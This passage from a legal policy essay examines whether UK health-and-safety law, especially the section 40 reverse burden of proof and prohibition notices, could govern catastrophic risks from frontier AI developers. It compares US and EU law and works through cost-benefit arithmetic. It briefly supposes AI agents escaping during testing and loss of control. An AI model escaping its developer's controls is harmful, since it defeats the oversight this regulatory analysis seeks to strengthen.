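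A duty like that could closely resemble section 3, but the committee's summary does not cover who would have to prove a breach. Without an express rule, a court would start from the presumption of innocence, and Lord Griffiths's warning in *Hunt* would make it reluctant to put the burden of proof on the developer. The committee also wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, whereas section 40 leaves much of that decision to juries, one case at a time. The committee's approach is better for a danger that could affect the whole country, although a jury can still decide whether a company skipped an obvious precaution.

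The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) came out two months earlier. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations would put due diligence duties on developers and on the organisations that use their systems. These would be duties to take care, unlike the due diligence defences in food and trading law. Human rights also cover discrimination and privacy, which section 3 mostly does not.

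### What the government wants

Ministers have rejected a general law on frontier AI. On 6 December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed one. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that he also opposed a legal duty to test models independently before release, and said no country could pass such a law on its own. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

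The worry about access is reasonable, because Britain depends on American and Chinese models. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. But some evidence suggests that regulation would have only a modest effect on releases. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece against more regulation, cites research which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The gap is only four percentage points, even though the EU has a dedicated AI law and Britain doesn't. These figures count releases, so they don't show how much harm missing the most capable model would do. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

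The government's position is less hands-off than Reynolds's interview suggests. In October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Narayan also said the government was considering how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against loss of control as well as AI-enabled hacking, for example by having organisations report near misses.

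The Bill is mainly about protecting essential services such as energy, water and health. It also covers data centres that serve the UK wherever their owners are established, as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains. Ministers have since asked for more:

- In August they sought power to order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier on national security grounds. The government could do this without naming the supplier publicly, according to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*.
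- On 19 October they tabled an amendment to help the government understand AI cyber incidents and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that secondary legislation and consultation will follow.

Smith thinks the October clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. She also thinks the Bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. That might not cover the laboratory in the hospital case, because the hospital never bought anything from it.

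Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November. Six days later the government was still promising to pass the Bill, which will require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, also called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check that developers are managing the risks.

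These measures would give the state more information and some power to intervene. As ministers have described them, none would require a developer to prove in court that it could not reasonably have done more. They would still help a later prosecution, since a report filed within 24 hours is good evidence of what happened.

### Would the courts accept it?

*Chargot* upheld section 40, but that would not automatically protect a new clause about AI. Since *Sheldrake*, British courts have had to assess each reverse burden in its own context. The model clause would have a good chance of being upheld, because it applies only to companies, nobody could go to prison under it unless the prosecution proved its case in the ordinary way, and developers choose their business and know far more about it than the regulator does. A company's best counterargument would be that it can't prove a negative about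 a technology nobody fully understands.

The British cases do not bind courts outside the UK. This matters most in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based and the constitution sets stricter limits on shifting the burden of proof to the defendant.

The main American case is *In re Winship* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court held that the constitution's guarantee of due process requires the prosecution to prove beyond reasonable doubt every fact necessary to constitute the crime. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a purse, while accepting that the evidence might not prove this beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court reversed that decision.

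In the two murder cases discussed earlier, the US Supreme Court struck down Maine's law (*Mullaney v Wilbur*, 1975) but upheld New York's (*Patterson v New York*, 1977), because New York had not made the absence of emotional disturbance part of the crime. American legislators can therefore require a defendant to prove a separate defence, but not to disprove an element of the offence.

A rule like section 40 would be unconstitutional in the United States if the court treated reasonable practicability as part of the offence, as *Davies* did. A state could try to avoid this problem by making it a crime to expose people to a serious risk from a frontier model, with reasonable practicability as a separate defence for the developer to prove. *Patterson* might allow this, although the court in that case warned that there are limits to how far states can redefine crimes.

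American regulators have managed without a rule like section 40 in some similar cases. In *United States v Park* (1975), prosecutors charged the president of a supermarket chain after inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. The Supreme Court allowed executives to argue that they had been powerless to prevent a violation. Executives who argued this had, in effect, an evidential burden. They had to produce some evidence, but the government still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

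These limits apply to criminal trials. A drug company has to show American regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and this is not generally thought to violate the presumption of innocence. Wasil and colleagues' proposal would therefore be much easier to adopt in the United States than section 40.

### The European alternative

The EU has changed the burden of proof in claims for compensation instead. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

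Courts must presume a defect if, for example, the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence despite a court order, or the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. They must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes these excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

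This rule is milder than section 40 because the claimant still has to prove part of the case, and the company risks paying compensation rather than being convicted of a crime. A company can also avoid the presumption about withheld evidence by handing over its records, much as it could under the disclosure rule suggested earlier.

But the Directive only helps after somebody has suffered damage. Even if Britain adopted it, it would do little about the hospital case, because the laboratory was testing a model it had never put on the market. The hospital couldn't claim under it either, because only individuals can.

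## What could such a rule do about catastrophic AI harm, and what could it not?

The most useful feature of such a rule for preventing catastrophic harm is that the state can act before anyone is hurt. Under the model clause, prosecutors could charge a developer whose hacking agent escaped from a test and, by luck, disrupted nothing important. They could also charge a developer that kept a dangerous model on a poorly protected server, even if nobody had stolen it. Lapses like these are probably much more common than disasters, so courts could punish many of them before one killed somebody.

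Because a developer may have to justify itself, the reverse burden gives it another reason to record which safeguards it considered, and to find any it missed before a prosecutor's expert does. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes similar incentives in nuclear energy. It cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that thorough records of how an operator manages risk can reduce its liability and help it get insurance.

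The regulator also doesn't have to name the missing safeguard. That helps when the science moves quickly, since a regulation requiring a particular test could be out of date within a year. Under a duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, developers have to keep up with the research themselves.

But these incentives have a gap. The burden moves to the developer only after the prosecution has proved a risk, and the best evidence of risk may come from the developer's own tests. A developer that avoids testing for dangerous abilities may leave prosecutors with no evidence. Kierans and colleagues report that nuclear governance in Japan before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Section 40 alone would not stop an AI company from doing the same.

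### Punishment after a disaster

Criminal trials are slow. Wessex Water pleaded guilty in November 2026 over an explosion in 2020. After a delay like that, the AI model involved would be long obsolete, and its developer might have released several more powerful ones.

Fines also deter less when the harm far exceeds the company's value. Suppose a model causes a disaster that kills a million people. At a round £2 million for each death, the loss is £2 trillion. A developer worth £100 billion can lose only a twentieth of that amount, and its shareholders would lose no more if the disaster were ten times worse.

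This also weakens deterrence before any disaster. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is £200 million to the public but only £10 million to the shareholders. Shareholders who cared only about money would therefore pay no more than £10 million to prevent it. A bigger fine would not raise that amount, because the disaster would already have cost them the whole company.

Prosecuting near misses works better because the company can still pay. A 1 in 10 chance of a £1 billion fine costs a developer £100 million on average, ten times the average cost of the threat of ruin in this example. Courts can already impose fines that large, but they would far exceed the usual fines for health and safety offences.

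The threat of prison doesn't depend on the company's wealth. But the maximum sentence under the 1974 Act is two years, however many people a breach kills.

Victims wouldn't receive the fine, since it goes to the state, but a separate insurance scheme could pay some of them. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for radiation damage at the most that insurance will cover. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage itself. An AI scheme would have the same problem, because no insurer could cover £2 trillion.

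### How an inspector can stop an activity

Section 40 does not stop a release, so a developer could publish a model today and justify the release in court years later. To stop it, an inspector would need one of the two kinds of notice under the 1974 Act.

An improvement notice orders a company to correct a breach of safety law. HSE's *Types of notice* explains that the inspector must identify the legal provision breached, give reasons and give the company at least 21 days to comply. An appeal suspends the notice, so a developer could release its model while the tribunal was considering the case.

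A prohibition notice is much stronger. An inspector can serve one if they think an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. They can do so before the activity starts, even if the danger is not imminent and the company has not broken any law. The notice can take effect immediately, and an appeal does not suspend it unless the tribunal agrees. Ignoring the notice is a crime even if the tribunal later cancels it.

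In principle, this suits a planned AI release well. After a train crash near Paddington in 1999, a judge accepted in *Railtrack v Smallwood* that even a remote risk of serious injury could justify a notice. The High Court followed that decision in *Rotary Yorkshire Ltd v Hague* (2014), but said that the risk must be more than trivial or fanciful.

### Who must prove what on appeal

A company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal against an enforcement notice. Section 40 doesn't apply there, because an appeal is not a prosecution, but tribunals divide the burden of proof in much the same way. The inspector must show that there was a risk, and the company must then show that it did everything reasonably practicable. *The first word in Enforcement Notices* (2016), from the barristers' chambers Pump Court, traces this rule to *Readmans v Leeds City Council* (1992). *Reddish Demolition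 Ltd v Andrew Woodall*, a 2018 employment tribunal decision about a man working on a roof, stated the same rule. Both sides need only prove their case on the balance of probabilities, so the inspector has an easier task than a prosecutor.

This rule is hard to reconcile with an inspector's power to stop an activity that breaks no law. Under that power, it shouldn't matter that the company did everything reasonably practicable to make the activity safe. If nobody knew how to make a dangerous model safer, the developer might win its appeal on the *Readmans* approach even though the danger remained. An AI statute should say plainly that the regulator can still stop the model's release in such a case.

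The leading case on the evidence a tribunal can consider is the UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). In April 2013, inspectors on a North Sea installation thought corrosion had made the stairs and walkways to the helideck unsafe and served a prohibition notice. Chevron later had the metal tested. All of it passed the British strength standard except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with a fire axe.

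The inspector argued that the tribunal should ignore the tests, because nobody could have known the results when he served the notice. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a tribunal must decide whether there really was a risk at that time and can use evidence that appeared later. Lady Black said this was no criticism of inspectors, who often have to act urgently on incomplete information. She thought they might feel freer to serve a notice, knowing that a tribunal could correct a mistake.

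That arrangement is sensible for AI too. A regulator could stop a release on a reasonable suspicion, and the developer could use the pause to show that the suspicion was wrong. But showing that a model is safe is much harder than testing a walkway.

The *Rotary Yorkshire* case shows that a regulator can act before anyone has proof. Inspectors at a building site in Leeds found exposed high-voltage conductors that they believed were switched off, but nobody there could prove it. The company's project manager accepted that the safe approach was to assume a conductor was live until somebody proved it dead. A test the next day showed that the conductors had been dead. After *Chevron*, such a result could get a notice cancelled, but the notice would still have kept people out of the room overnight.

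In a more recent example, *Mr Shabir Ahmed and Miss Bethany Ahmed v Tania Bernice Shiffer* (2023), an employment tribunal upheld two prohibition notices over unsupported chimney masonry at a shop in Keighley. It said it would have cancelled them if a structural engineer or another competent person had shown that the risk had been dealt with. The tribunal had heard that a report would cost a few hundred pounds. A frontier developer can't buy an equivalent report, because there is no settled method for an expert to follow.

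Inspectors also need their own evidence. *TNT UK Ltd v Zahir Agha*, heard in 2017, concerned potholes at a parcel depot. The inspector had not measured the potholes or marked them on a plan at the time, and the employment tribunal cancelled his improvement notice. An AI regulator would similarly need to test a model itself or get reliable test results from someone else.

A prohibition notice binds whoever controls the activity, so it could stop a developer from publishing a model's weights but couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. Inspectors also can't serve binding notices on government bodies or prosecute them, which probably protects AISI even when it runs a test like the one of Claude Mythos 5.

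### What a million deaths does to the arithmetic

HSE's method for pricing a precaution at a chemical plant works the same way for a disaster that kills a million people. If the chance of the disaster is again 1 in 10,000 and preventing each death is worth £2 million, removing the risk completely is worth £200 million.

The gross disproportion test can require the company to spend more than that. HSE expects duty-holders to consider how severe a major accident would be and allows a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk is higher. With a factor of 10, the highest HSE has suggested, the duty could require safeguards costing up to £2 billion.

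The table shows what happens if the probability is a hundred times lower or higher.

| Chance of the disaster | Benefit of removing the risk | Most the duty could demand | Must the developer buy a £1 billion safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | £2 million | £20 million | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | £200 million | £2 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | £20 billion | £200 billion | Yes |

A £1 billion safeguard that removes the whole risk would be reasonably practicable if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 20,000. A developer that didn't buy it would have to persuade the jury that the chance was probably lower than that. If the safeguard would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 1 in 2,000. The jury would therefore need to know both how likely the disaster was and how well the safeguard would have worked.

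Nobody can measure either number nearly that precisely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable". It contrasts AI with industries that use numerical limits, such as American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. It concludes that AI risk estimates should inform decisions about releasing a model but not determine them. But in a trial over an expensive safeguard, a company's guilt could depend on such an estimate.

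Disagreement between experts is another difficulty, because the verdict can depend on how jurors combine their estimates. Suppose the jurors think there is a 90% chance that the developer's expert is right and the risk was 1 in a million, and a 10% chance that the prosecution's expert is right and it was 1 in 100. If they ask only which expert is probably right, the developer did not need to buy the safeguard. If they average the estimates using those probabilities as weights, the risk is about 1 in 1,000. The safeguard then costs only half its benefit, so the developer clearly should have bought it.

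Averaging fits the *Edwards* test better, because the company has to weigh the risk in advance, when it doesn't know which expert is right. But it means a high estimate of the risk can decide the case even if the jury thinks that estimate is probably wrong. The judge would have to explain this carefully, since jurors who have just heard about the balance of probabilities may assume they should choose the more likely estimate.

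The rule would work best against failures to use cheap safeguards. In the hospital example, disconnecting the test machines from the internet costs so little that the developer should do it at any probability in the table.

### Would it amount to a ban?

If a developer had a budget of £2 billion, a prosecutor could nearly always suggest another precaution it could have taken, such as testing for another month, hiring more people to attack the model or releasing it to fewer customers. The developer might fear that it could never prove it had done enough.

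It could, if each further precaution achieved less than the last. Suppose each extra month of testing and repairs halves the remaining risk but costs the developer £300 million in lost sales. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000, the first month prevents £100 million of expected harm, the second £50 million and the third £25 million. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £1 billion on the first month and £500 million on the second, but only £250 million on the third. It would therefore have to wait two months, and could then release the model.

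If the risk starts at 1 in 100, the same calculation gives a wait of nine months. If it starts at 1 in a million, the developer doesn't have to wait at all, and the jury might think the risk too fanciful to count under the offence anyway. In these examples the duty at most delays a release, and the length of the delay again depends on a probability nobody knows.

The developer is in a much worse position if more testing wouldn't reduce the risk, or if nobody can tell whether it would. The only reliable precaution may then be to keep the model off the market, or not to build it.

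### Can the duty require a company not to build?

Section 3 requires an employer to conduct its business "in such a way as to ensure" people's safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. A developer could argue that these words govern how it does its work, not whether it does it. That argument would be strong if the prosecution said the company should have closed, but weaker if the prosecution objected to a single model, since a company can drop one product and carry on.

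Safety law already makes employers give up dangerous methods. Under the rules on working at height, which the *Reddish* tribunal quoted, nobody should work at height if it is reasonably practicable to do the job safely some other way. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to use a less capable model if it could do the same job safely. But the height rules restrict only how a job, such as mending a roof, is done. The AI rule would not help much if the dangerous ability is the reason for building the model.

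Under the *Edwards* test, the cost of not building a model is whatever the developer gives up. If the developer expected £30 billion in profit, a disproportion factor of 10 would require it to abandon the model once the chance of a million deaths was above about 1 in 670. At 1 in 10,000, it could go ahead after taking the cheaper precautions.

*Edwards* refers to the owner's money, time and trouble, so it is unclear whether a jury's calculation should also include patients who would miss out on a medicine the model might have helped discover. The developer might also argue that a rival would build a similar model anyway. If that is true, stopping would prevent less harm, but accepting the argument would give every company in a race the same excuse.

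HSE has a separate principle for extreme risks. A draft of its cost-benefit guidance, held by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2004), rules out any activity in a region of "unacceptable" risk, whatever the cost of stopping it, unless someone can modify the activity to reduce the risk. That comes much closer to a duty not to build, but it is a regulator's policy and doesn't bind a jury.

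The limits used with this principle may also allow a catastrophic risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million of Britain's roughly 70 million people at random. Each person's yearly risk is about 1 in 700,000, well below the unacceptable level. A limit on individual risk would therefore allow the system, so Parliament would also need a limit on total harm.

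A jury could reasonably find that a developer should have delayed or dropped a particular model, especially if a safer one would have served the same purpose. But a jury is poorly suited to decide whether anyone should build a whole class of systems, because that requires weighing benefits and harms to people who are not in court, and the trial would come after the company had made its choice. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits.

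### What would have to stand beside the rule

Uncertainty about a model's risk would stop its release only if the developer needed approval first. An approval requirement wouldn't produce a reliable estimate of that risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest relying mainly on what a model can do, which is easier to test. For example, a regulator could require specified protections for any model that can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon.

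Approval at release would still be too late for some dangers, such as theft or an escape during testing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that testing is only part of the evidence. On that view, a regulator should examine a developer's plans before a major training run and again before the company uses the model internally. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company was going to do anyway. Section 40 would help with this problem, because a company with an approved safety case could still face trial.

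The regulator would also need the power to halt training, testing or release when new evidence appears. The prohibition notice is a good model, particularly because it stays in force during an appeal. An AI version should cover other harms as well as personal injury, and appeals should go to people who can judge the technical evidence. The 1974 Act already allows expert assessors to sit with an employment tribunal, although none did in the *TNT* case.

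Developers would also have to disclose their test results, serious incidents and near misses to the regulator. The law would need to require the tests too, or a company could avoid disclosing results by not testing. This information would make it easier for prosecutors to prove a risk, and a company would gain much less from not looking for one. Inspectors would learn about a dangerous model in time to stop its release.
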